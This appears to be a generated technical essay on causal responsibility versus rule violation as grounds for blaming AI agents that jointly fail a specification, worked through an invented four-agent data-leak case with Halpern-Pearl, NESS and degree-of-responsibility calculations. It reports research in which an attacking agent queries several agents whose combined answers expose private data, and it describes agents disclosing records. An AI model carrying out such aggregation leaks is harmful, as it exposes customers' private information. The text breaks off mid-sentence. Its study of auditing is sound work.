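# Causal Responsibility and Rule Violation as Grounds for Blame When AI Agents Jointly Fail a Specification

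## The question an auditor faces when several agents fail together

An auditor can blame AI agents for a failure they produced together on two grounds, causal responsibility and rule violation. An agent is to blame on the first ground if its conduct made a difference to the failure, and on the second if it broke a rule that applied to it. Theories of actual causation, which determine what caused a particular outcome in a particular run, make the causal ground precise. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, does the same for rule violation. Often the same agents are to blame on both grounds, but when they aren't, the auditor has to know which ground a finding of blame is based on.

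*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that would call for an audit. A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The auditor then has to establish what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Responsibility is harder to determine when several agents contributed to the result. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) notes that separating the agents' contributions is not trivial, particularly when early decisions shape later ones. An external auditor, who is independent of both the developer and the operator, also sees only what those two choose to disclose or must disclose by law.

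### Agents, specifications and norms

The agents here are large language models inside software that lets them work in a loop. The model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out (by querying a database or sending an email, for example), observes the result and repeats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, calls a system multi-agent when more than one agent operates in it and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They may do this through messages, structured calls between programs, or just a folder that both read and write. Two running copies of the same design count as two agents, since each has its own context.

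The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents on purpose. The exceptions were mostly coding tools, where one agent starts several workers on parallel sub-tasks, and tightly scoped service systems, where one agent hands a query to a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. The problem arises even in the second arrangement, a chain of stages that is about the simplest kind of multi-agent deployment.

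A specification is a statement of what the whole system must or must not do. An auditor checks it against a trace, the ordered record of what the agents did and exchanged in one run, and the trace either satisfies the specification or fails it. The check can be quite literal. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each step of a run as $(n_i, a_i, r_i, i)$: the name of the tool, the arguments the agent gave it, the result, and the step's place in the sequence. They then write rules in a temporal logic. In

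$$\mathsf{G}(\text{search} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{cite})$$

the letter G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at that point or a later one", so a trace satisfies the rule only if a citation eventually follows every search. A program can decide this without anyone's judgement. It can also tell apart two runs that end in the same answer. In one of their examples an agent searches a code base, reads a file and answers; in the other it gives the identical answer from memory. The first trace satisfies the rules and the second violates them. Where several agents are at work, each step also needs the name of whoever acted, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating faults in multi-agent runs, includes in its records.

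Some violations are final as soon as they occur. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, check a customer-service agent against European data-protection rules. One rule is that once a person has asked for erasure, no later event may disclose that person's data. In their worked example, a customer asks for erasure at the ninth event and the agent discloses her email address at the eleventh. The trace fails at the eleventh event, and no later event can reverse the failure. A rule that something must eventually happen is different, because it can still be satisfied until the run ends.

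A specification constrains the run but does not settle which agent had to do what, so an auditor also needs norms. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission addressed to an agent or a group, and a breach is conduct by an agent that violates a norm addressed to it. A system norm applies to the behaviour of the whole system, while an agent norm binds one agent. In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) write $O_p(a)$, $F_p(a)$ and $P_p(a)$ for party $p$'s obligation, prohibition and permission with respect to action $a$, so every norm is labelled with the party it binds. They start from the auditor's problem, where the agents' joint behaviour has violated a specification and it is still open whether any agent is to blame. In their example, two robots must lift each package together, but one tries twice to lift and gets no help either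 time. A record of completed actions would contain no lift and would not show which robot held back, so Kharraz and colleagues keep a separate trace of what each robot attempted.

### A leaked customer record

This report uses one invented case throughout. A company uses four agents in a chain to prepare files and send them to outside recipients. Under the specification, no unredacted customer record may leave the company, and a record counts as unredacted if what has left identifies the customer. A leak occurs if a file is sent unredacted and unblocked. One day, all three conditions were met and a customer record leaked.

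| Agent | Norm | Conduct in the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Redactor | Must redact the customer record | Did not redact it |
| Reviewer | Must block unredacted files | Did not block the file |
| Sender | Must send every file not blocked | Sent the file |
| Logger | Must record the time of dispatch | Did not record it |

The sender has no duty to look inside a file. Its only instruction is to send whatever the reviewer has not blocked, so in this run it would have broken a rule by holding the file back. The logger starts work only after the file is sent.

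### Four things that people call blame

"Which agent is to blame for the leak?" can mean at least four different things, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

An engineer who asks which agent is responsible wants to find the component to repair. Researchers call this failure attribution, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* defines it precisely as finding the earliest step at which the failure becomes inevitable, then naming the component responsible at that step. If a later agent has the explicit job of catching an error, the system can still recover until that agent misses it, so the failure is attributed to that agent. By that rule, the reviewer is responsible for the leak, not the redactor who made the original mistake. To name a component, the benchmark therefore needs both a causal judgment about whether the failure has become inevitable and a judgment about whether an agent had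 a duty to catch the error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues instead that a failure often has several plausible attributions, because several different sequences of steps would have been correct and the culprit depends on which one the observer has in mind.

Repair need not involve fault. The company might decide that the cheapest fix is to give the sender its own check, even though the sender did exactly as instructed. Aviation separates repair and fault on principle. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that investigations under the international convention on civil aviation exist solely to prevent further accidents and do not apportion blame or liability.

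A customer whose record leaked is more likely to want someone who answers for the failure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defines answerability as an obligation to justify and explain, and distinguishes it from blameworthiness, which makes a person a fitting target of resentment or indignation. An answerable person may have a good justification, and then the matter ends. Reid and colleagues think an AI agent cannot be answerable, because nobody can sanction it or hold it to account. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, and they divide the search for that party into two parts. Causal attribution finds the agent that produced the outcome, and principal attribution finds the accountable party behind that agent. Principal attribution can fail for mundane reasons, such as several parties sharing the account through which the agent acts.

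Moral blame requires more. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) require that the actor caused the outcome, could have chosen not to, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. They hold that AI systems do not meet these conditions because the systems cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion on the grounds that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding.

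Legal liability has its own conditions, which vary with the branch of law. According to Porter and colleagues, negligence requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. In product liability, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes firms liable for damage from defective products, including software, placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

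The choice between the causal ground and rule violation matters both for finding a component to repair and for finding someone to answer for the failure. Neither search requires the agents to be moral agents. A redactor that leaves a name in a file is a faulty component whether or not it could have chosen otherwise, and the party that built or ran it can answer for it. An auditor can also still speak of norms. Porter and colleagues allow that an AI system can have tasks, though not moral or legal duties. The redactor's "obligation" is then a task that someone gave it, and its breach is a failure at that task. The auditor can refer that failure to whoever assigned the task or supplied the agent. Porter and colleagues add that inquiries into liability and moral responsibility cannot stop at the AI system, even when its output caused the incident.

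Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still bring evidence about causation and the comparative fault of others, so it still matters which agent did what. If the company had bought its sender from an outside vendor, the vendor would have to deal with a finding against the sender, while the company would have to deal with a finding against the reviewer.

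### Who made the difference, and who broke a rule

The auditor can ask two questions when reading the trace of the leak. The causal question is whose conduct made the difference to the leak. The rule question is who broke a rule that applied to them. These correspond to two kinds of responsibility that Porter and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal responsibility, which means having been a cause, and role-responsibility, which consists of the tasks and duties that come with a role.

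The causal question comes first. In its rough form, most people would ask whether the leak would have happened if this agent had acted differently. If the redactor had redacted the record, there would have been nothing to leak. If the reviewer had blocked the file, or the sender had not sent it, it would have stayed in the company. But if the logger had been diligent, only the log would have changed. By this test, the redactor, the reviewer and the sender count as causes of the leak.

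The auditor answers the rule question by comparing each agent's conduct with its norm, line by line in the table. The redactor, the reviewer and the logger all failed to do what their norms required, but the sender complied.

Both lists contain the redactor and the reviewer. They disagree about the sender, which contributed to the leak by following its instructions, and about the logger, which broke its instructions without contributing to the leak. Neither disagreement looks like a slip in the reasoning. Someone who wants to know how the record got out cannot leave out the agent that sent it. Yet it seems odd to blame the sender when its only way of preventing the leak was to disobey. With the logger the oddity runs the other way: it is at fault, and the auditor has good reason to write it up, but it is hard to see why it should carry any blame *for the leak*. (The missing time of dispatch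 may also make the auditor's own work harder, which is a separate complaint.)

Two variants of the case, under the same specification, put more strain on each question.

In "two copies", two agents each send the unredacted record out of the company despite a prohibition, and either copy alone would be enough for the leak. This could easily happen with two running instances of one design because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a single flaw can repeat identically across all the instances. Both agents clearly broke the rule, but the causal question in its rough form is harder to answer, because if only one agent had held back, the other's copy would still have gone out.

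In "two fragments", two agents each release data that each is permitted to release, and only the two releases together identify the customer. Suppose one agent gives a recipient the postcode attached to an order, and the other gives the same recipient the date of birth attached to that order. Many customers share the postcode and many share the date of birth, but only one has both. An auditor can easily establish that both releases caused the identification, since the customer would have stayed anonymous if either agent had withheld its data, but will find no rule that either agent broke.

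There is good experimental evidence that agents leak data in this way. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each of several agents a harmless table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases, and let an attacking agent question them in turn. In one scenario, the combined answers revealed that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was privately monitoring himself for one. The study used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive target and some with a harmless one. With two of the models, defending agents that only reasoned step by step before answering blocked just 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive queries. The attacker started with a correct plan of what to ask, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical case. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) makes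 the related point, by analysis, that every agent in a chain can stay within its own leakage limit while the chain as a whole leaks considerably more.

Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for failures in which no single step is decisive and harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions. They think an auditor can attribute such a failure only to the participating agents as a group.

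## The counterfactual view: actual causes and degrees of responsibility

The case for blaming agents according to the difference they made starts from a premise that is hard to reject. If the leak would have happened in just the same way whatever an agent did, then the leak is not that agent's doing, however badly it behaved. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) similarly holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome of its action only if the action caused that outcome. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, point out that many legal settings also require "cause in fact" to be established before responsibility can be determined. In their example, two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. They, like many juries, would call fire A the actual cause, even if fire B was certain to destroy the house a little later.

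Halpern (2014) adds a practical reason in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, writing that people ascribe causes "so that we know what to do and not to do next ...". If an auditor finds that the reviewer's failure to block the file caused the leak, the company knows one change that would have prevented it. Correcting the logger's breach would not have. An auditor can also answer the causal question without a rulebook, and so can answer it in "two fragments", where no agent broke a rule. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to agents that act with some probability, and measures each agent's contribution by how the outcome would change if that agent had acted differently.

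### Structural causal models

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the auditor has to calculate it from a model. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations, and each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. The variables with equations are called endogenous. The rest, called exogenous, represent what the modeller takes as given, and one complete setting of them is called a context.

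Five endogenous variables are enough for the leak, each equal to 1 or 0:

- $R = 1$ if the redactor leaves the record unredacted
- $V = 1$ if the reviewer does not block the file
- $S = 1$ if the sender sends the file
- $G = 1$ if the logger does not record the time of dispatch
- $K = 1$ if a customer record leaks

The context covers everything that led the four agents to act as they did, such as their prompts and inputs. In the recorded run it makes $R$, $V$, $S$ and $G$ all equal to 1. The leak has the equation

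$$K = R \land V \land S$$

where $\land$ means "and". The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so the right side determines the left and never the reverse. If someone had prevented the leak by cutting the network connection, that would not have made the redactor redact anything.

To intervene on a variable is to discard its equation and set its value by hand, while every other equation stays as it was. The intervention $[R \leftarrow 0]$ makes the redactor do its job, and the model then gives $K = 0 \land 1 \land 1 = 0$, so there is no leak. (In practice the sender would have held a file that the reviewer had blocked. An auditor could add the equation $S = V$ to capture this, and none of the verdicts below would change.)

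The redactor and the reviewer contributed to the leak by omission. The counterfactual view treats omissions the same way as actions, because "did not block" is a value of a variable just as "sent" is. In Halpern's example, a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday. In a model with one variable for the treatment and one for the patient's condition, the lack of treatment is a cause of the patient still being sick on Tuesday.

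Randomness is harder to handle because the equations are deterministic, whereas a language model usually samples its output and may respond differently to the same input. Halpern deals with this by including whatever determines the outcome in the context. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers the assumption of determinism unnecessarily restrictive and defines actual causation without it. The trace shows how each random draw came out in the recorded run, but not what a later agent *would* have done with a different input, which we may only be able to give as a probability.

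### The but-for test and where it fails

The simplest causal test is whether the outcome would have occurred but for the event in question. Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases. The rough causal question about the leak applied this test, and the model gives the same answers in the main case. Each of $[R \leftarrow 0]$, $[V \leftarrow 0]$ and $[S \leftarrow 0]$ makes $K$ equal to 0, while $[G \leftarrow 0]$ leaves it at 1.

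For the two variants, let $A = 1$ mean that the first agent sends what it actually sent, and let $B = 1$ mean the same for the second agent. In "two fragments", $K = A \land B$, so each agent is a but-for cause.

In "two copies" either act is enough for a leak, so the equation is $K = A \lor B$, where $\lor$ means "or". $[A \leftarrow 0]$ gives $K = 0 \lor 1 = 1$, and $[B \leftarrow 0]$ also gives $K = 1$. By this test, neither agent caused the leak. Such overdetermination is the test's first well-known failure.

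The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause, even though she plainly broke it. The same structure arises in a chain of agents whenever a backup is ready to take over from an agent that fails. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and preemption as the two archetypes for testing a method of causal explanation.

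### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for idea but let the auditor apply it under a contingency, that is, after changing or fixing some other part of the situation. Their definition has three conditions. An event $X = x$, which may combine several variables, is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ in a given model and context if:

- **AC1.** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
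- **AC2.** Under some permitted contingency, $\varphi$ would not have happened if $X$ had had a different value.
- **AC3.** $X$ is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a forest fire, dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the difficult condition, because what counts as a cause depends on which contingencies it permits.

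In the 2005 form, the auditor divides the endogenous variables into a set $Z$, which contains $X$ and the process leading from $X$ to the outcome, and a set $W$ with all the rest. There must be a different value $x'$ for $X$ and some setting $w$ of $W$ such that

$$\text{(a)}\quad [X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad [X \leftarrow x,\ W' \leftarrow w,\ Z' \leftarrow z^*]\ \varphi \quad \text{for all } W' \subseteq W \text{ and } Z' \subseteq Z$$

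where $\neg\varphi$ means that the outcome does not happen and $z^*$ stands for the values that the variables in $Z$ actually had. Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency, and the contingency may be contrary to fact. Part (b) limits the abuse of that freedom. As long as $X$ keeps its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even if the auditor makes only some of the changes in $W$ and returns any of the variables in $Z$ to their actual values.

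In "two copies", the first agent's act is an actual cause of the leak. To show this, let $W$ contain only $B$, and set $B$ to 0. If $A = 0$ as well, there is no leak, so (a) holds. If $A = 1$, there is a leak whether $B$ is 0 or 1, so (b) holds. By symmetry, the second agent's act is also an actual cause.

The rock-throwing case shows why part (b) is needed. The model needs a variable for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In the contingency where Suzy does not throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on whether Billy throws, so his throw satisfies (a). But (b) requires the bottle to shatter in that contingency even when the variable for Billy's rock hitting is set back to its actual value. His rock did not actually hit, so the bottle does not shatter, and his throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw satisfies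 both parts.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaces all this with something simpler. The auditor may no longer change other variables, only freeze them at the values $w^*$ that they actually had:

$$[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w^*]\ \neg\varphi$$

Part (b) then holds automatically and can be omitted. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because the bottle survives if she does not throw and Billy's miss is held fixed.

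In "two copies" the verdict does change. With $B$ frozen at 1, the leak happens whatever the first agent does, so $A = 1$ is not a cause by itself. Only setting both variables to 0 prevents the leak, so the cause is the combination $A = 1 \land B = 1$, and each agent's act is *part of* a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. If the auditor counts parts as causes, both definitions pick out the same agents in all three versions of the leak.

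In other cases, the two definitions disagree about what counts as a cause. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the 2005 one, but the converse is false. Suppose that candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets no votes. Under the 2005 definition, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, the result would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters switching to C would then have left A and C tied. The 2015 definition rules out that contingency because those eight people did not vote for C.

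Halpern also describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes under either definition. If 80 kilograms are enough, only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 definition. Under the 2005 definition, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms. Halpern is unsure which answer is right. He notes that under the law the smaller company would typically count as a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on how much the other company could have dumped.

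He also concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is right, and settles for showing that his is useful. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that some authors have given up on a single definition and argue for several notions of actual cause. Recent applied work nonetheless relies on the 2015 form. *AUDITA* (2026), a framework for auditing incidents in multi-agent systems, uses it to decide which messages caused an adverse outcome. Even in this simpler form, deciding whether one event is a cause is NP-complete, so the work can grow very rapidly with the number of variables. AUDITA therefore searches exhaustively only within a slice of the incident.

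### Degrees of responsibility

So far causation has been all or nothing. If Mr B wins an election 11–0, each of his eleven voters is a cause of his victory, and if he wins 6–5, so is each of his six. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, think that a voter in the landslide bears less responsibility than a voter in the close race. They define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

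$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

At 6–5, Mr B would have lost if any one of his six voters had switched. No other change is needed, so $k = 0$ and each of the six has degree 1. At 11–0, one voter's switch would change the winner only if five *other* voters had already switched, making the result 6–5. So $k = 5$, and each voter's degree is 1/6.

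The same calculation gives the causal verdicts on the leak:

| Version | Agent | Other changes needed ($k$) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case, $K = R \land V \land S$ | Redactor | 0 | 1 |
| | Reviewer | 0 | 1 |
| | Sender | 0 | 1 |
| | Logger | No changes are enough | 0 |
| "Two copies", $K = A \lor B$ | Each agent | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Two fragments", $K = A \land B$ | Each agent | 0 | 1 |

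In "two copies", the leak does not depend on the first agent while the second also sends. Changing $B$ to 0 makes $K = A$, so the leak then depends on the first agent. This takes one change, so the first agent's degree is $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. The logger's degree is 0 because $G$ does not appear in the equation for $K$, so no change to the other agents' conduct could make the leak depend on the logger. AUDITA obtains the same $1/(k+1)$ degrees from the 2015 definition, using a correspondence between the sizes of causes under the two definitions. In "two copies" the combined cause has two members, so each gets 1/2.

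These numbers are not shares of the blame, since they add up to 3 in the main case and to 6 in the 6–5 election. AUDITA explicitly warns against reading them as an allocation, which would need a rule such as the Shapley value to divide a fixed total. They are better read as a guide to repair. Chockler and Halpern connect the measure to fault tolerance, because changing a component with degree 1 is enough to change the outcome. Correcting any agent with degree 1 would have prevented the leak, whereas in "two copies" the company would have had to correct both.

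The degrees in the table work less well as a measure of blame. An agent that broke a prohibition in "two copies" scores half as much as an agent that did only what it was permitted to do in "two fragments". With a hundred copies, each sender's degree would fall to 1/100, so adding culprits reduces the responsibility of each. The auditor can recover some of this lost responsibility by looking further back. If both copies are instances of one design with the same flaw, a variable $D$ for the flaw, with $A = D$ and $B = D$, has degree 1, because correcting the design would have stopped both.

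Halpern calls the measure naive. He considers using $1/2^k$ instead, which shrinks faster as $k$ grows but would leave every figure in the table unchanged. He also worries that the measure ignores how many votes each voter controls. Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, both can split their blocks, and both support Mr B. The smaller voter has degree 1/2, and would still have 1/2 with a single vote against the other's thousand. One remedy is to use the share of possible changes to the larger block that would make the smaller voter decisive, which is 3/8 here. Experiments that Halpern cites suggest that people assign responsibility roughly in line with the $1/(k+1)$ formula, but also consider how many different ways someone could have been decisive.

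Degrees of responsibility become hard to calculate for larger systems. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which applies a similar measure to computer-controlled machines, finds exact degrees intractable and approximates them by random sampling.

### What the agents knew

Degrees of responsibility take the facts as known, but the agents may not have known them. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent knew or should have known. The auditor lists the situations $(M, u)$ that the agent considered possible before it acted, each a model with a context, and weights the degree of responsibility in each by its probability:

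$$\text{degree of blame} = \sum_{(M,u)} \Pr(M,u) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } (M,u)$$

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which he has. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each man considered ten situations equally likely, and his shot would be fatal in only one of them, so each has degree of blame $\frac{1}{10} \times 1 + \frac{9}{10} \times 0 = \frac{1}{10}$. If the man with the live bullet had been certain that he had a blank, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0.

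In the leak, all three agents have degree of responsibility 1, but their degrees of blame can differ, as some invented figures show. If the reviewer could see that the file was unredacted and was certain that the sender would send anything the reviewer did not block, the reviewer's degree of blame is 1. If the redactor knew it was leaving the record unchanged but expected the reviewer to catch nine in ten such files, its degree of blame is 0.1. The sender cannot see inside the files, and if it had reason to expect one in a hundred unblocked files to be unredacted, its degree of blame is 0.01.

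The sender's figure seems about right, but the redactor's does not. It would be odd if an agent that neglected its only task could defend itself by citing the quality of the agent checking its work. Part of the answer may lie in which beliefs are used to assess blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had never heard of the side effects, his blame is 0 relative to what he believed, but a lawyer might argue that he should have known about them because they are documented in the medical literature. The definition works with either set of beliefs and provides no way to choose between them. Saying what an agent *should* have known involves a claim about its duties, so an auditor who uses degrees of blame still has to consider rules.

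Judging agents by their beliefs can also excuse too much. Suppose each agent in "two copies" was certain the other would send the record. Beckers examines an account, based on work by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent is responsible only if it believed its act made the outcome more likely. Neither agent believed this, so on this account neither is responsible for a leak they both took part in. Beckers finds that unacceptable and adds that an agent is also responsible if, by its own beliefs, it could have made itself less likely to be a cause without making the outcome more likely. Each agent could have done so by not sending the record.

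### The NESS test

The main rival to the Halpern-Pearl definition comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who built on Hart and Tony Honoré. He proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all actually held and together were sufficient for the outcome, and the set would no longer be sufficient without it.

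In "two copies", the set containing only $A = 1$ is sufficient for the leak and the empty set is not, so the first agent's act is a cause. The same argument applies to the second agent's act. The auditor doesn't have to imagine that the other agent held back, and each act is a whole cause, not just part of one. In the main case, the sufficient set is $\{R = 1, V = 1, S = 1\}$, and removing any member makes it insufficient. The logger's omission is not necessary to any sufficient set. The test therefore identifies the same agents as the Halpern-Pearl definition in every version of the leak.

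Halpern objects that Wright never defined "sufficient". Suppose that Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for death, and the drinking alone would not be, so Claire's act seems to pass Wright's test. Wright would add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern asks why the set needs that condition, and where such additions stop. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers with structural equations. A set of conditions is sufficient for an outcome if, given those conditions, the outcome's equation yields it whatever values the other variables take. An event is then a cause if a chain of direct NESS steps leads from it to the outcome. In a model with a variable for whether the poison killed Pamela, no such chain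 leads from Claire's act to the death.

Because the plain NESS test allows chains of causes, it can count a refusal to do harm as a cause of that harm. Beckers describes a trainee assassin who loses his nerve, which leads his supervisor to shoot the victim instead. The trainee's not shooting is sufficient for the supervisor's shot, and her shot is sufficient for the death, so the test counts his not shooting as a cause of the death. Similarly, if a sender agent refused to send an unredacted file and a backup then sent it, the refusal would be a cause of the leak. Beckers's counterfactual version blocks this result by also requiring that, for some alternative action, the agent would not have caused the outcome by the same path or a shortened form of it. If the trainee had shot, he would have caused the death directly, which is the same path with the supervisor removed, so his not shooting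 fails the requirement.

Beckers also has a counterexample to the 2015 definition, adapted from a story about a loaded gun. In a version with agents, one agent leaves an unredacted file in a folder for a second agent to send. The second does not send it, and because it does not, a third sends out its own copy. It seems wrong to say that the first agent caused the leak, since its file was never sent. Yet under the 2015 definition its act is part of a cause, because there would have been no leak if the first agent had left no file and the second had tried to send one, and neither change is enough alone. Under the NESS test, with or without Beckers's addition, the act is not part of a cause, because the file in the folder could lead to a leak only if an agent sent it, and none did. An auditor of a system with backups has good reason to prefer Beckers's version, at least where the two tests disagree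 in this way.

### The sender that followed its instructions

The sender followed its only instruction, yet it gets degree 1 under all of these tests, the same as two agents that failed at their tasks. Many people would take that as proof that degree of responsibility measures something other than blame.

Defenders of the measure can accept the point and still keep most of their position. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, and say that both matter to moral questions. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done. The sender's score means only that the leak depended on the sender. This is useful to know because a check at the sender's stage would have stopped the leak even with the redactor and reviewer both failing.

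*VerifyMAS* (2026), a method for attributing failures in multi-agent systems, includes an instruction to leave out agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed to the failure. The sender's action contributed on every causal test above, so the sender is not exempt unless "contributed" means something more than "caused".

A better reply is that the sender's degree of *blame* was only 0.01 on the figures above. This reply works, but only because the sender didn't know what was in the file, not because it followed its instruction. If the company gave the same sender a preview of every file, its degree of blame would rise to 1, although it would still be following its instruction exactly. Perhaps an agent that knowingly sends out a customer record deserves that score. But someone who thinks the instruction should excuse the sender cannot express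 that view in this framework, because the equation for $K$ does not include the instruction. The auditor would have to add something to the framework to account for it, such as a ranking of the counterfactual situations by how normal they are.

### The choice of variables

A more serious objection is that the verdict depends on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern gives a case that carries over directly to "two copies". The modeller adds a variable $N$ that equals 1 if *only* the second agent sends the record, and the leak occurs if $A = 1$ or $N = 1$. The new model predicts a leak in exactly the same circumstances as the old one. But in the recorded run $N$ was 0, and with $N$ frozen at 0 the leak depends on the first agent alone. The first agent's act is now a cause by itself and the second agent's is not part of any cause, so a vendor that had supplied the second agent would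 have a reason to prefer this model.

Omissions raise the same difficulty. Billy's doctor forgot to treat him, but the hospital may have a hundred doctors, any of whom could have done so. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all hundred omissions are causes of his illness. Halpern's first answer is to leave out the other 99, since treating Billy was only one doctor's job. That is sensible, but the modeler has then used a norm to decide which omissions to include. The company may likewise run a dozen other agents that had access to the file and, unlike the logger, could have stopped the leak. The auditor leaves them out of the model because stopping the leak was not their task.

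The choice of what to treat as background matters even more, because only endogenous variables can be causes. In the model of the leak, the company's decision not to give the sender a check is part of the context, so it cannot count as a cause. Suppose the auditor adds a variable $I$, equal to 1 if the company leaves the check out, and assumes that a sender with a check would have held back any unredacted file. Then $[I \leftarrow 0]$ gives $K = 0$, and the company's decision has degree 1 alongside the three agents.

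Halpern and Pearl regard dependence on the model as a strength. They write that it "moves the question of actual causality to the right arena", a debate over which model better represents the aspects of the world that matter. Lawyers and others argue this way all the time, and a formal model at least makes the disagreement explicit. Halpern adds that people with different purposes can reasonably choose different variables. After a drunk teenager dies in a car crash, a road engineer may look at the sharp bend and a politician at the drinking age, and each may learn something useful.

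This is a good defence of using causal findings for repair, where several parties can each find something to fix without harm. It is weaker when the parties disagree about who should be held responsible for the leak, since each can propose the model that suits it, and Halpern accepts that the framework has no technique for settling such disputes. With AI agents, experiments can settle some of them. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, resamples one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, which tests the model's equations. Such experiments cannot establish whether the company's decision to leave out the check should be treated as a variable or as part of the background.

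## Dividing blame for a joint outcome among the agents

Degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total, because each measures how close one agent's act came to deciding the outcome. Three agents can each be decisive, and a high degree for one does not lower the others' degrees.

An auditor deciding what to repair doesn't need degrees of blame that add up to a total, but a company splitting a bill does. Suppose the company has to pay compensation for the leak, and three vendors supplied the redactor, the reviewer and the sender. All three agents have degree 1, so the company can't use these degrees to split the bill. Defendants in court have the same problem. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, note that under joint and several liability an injured party can recover the full damages from any one defendant, who may then try to recover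 part from the others. They expect degrees of blameworthiness to matter when the defendants divide the damages among themselves.

### Group blameworthiness and the Shapley value

The auditor needs a total amount of blame before dividing it among the agents. Friedenberg and Halpern start from a case in which a hundred fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all do, and the fish die out. If an agent's blame depends on how much it believed its own act raised the probability of the outcome, each fisherman's blame is close to 0. The same thing happened in "two copies" when each agent was certain that the other would send the record. Beckers dealt with this by adding a condition on the individual agent, whereas Friedenberg and Halpern ask what the agents could have done as a group.

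They compare two probability distributions over what might happen. One, $E_1$, describes the agents as they were. The other, $E_2$, is one that a group $A$ could have brought about by coordinating, for example by installing sensors to monitor each fisherman's catch. The group's blameworthiness for an outcome $\varphi$ is

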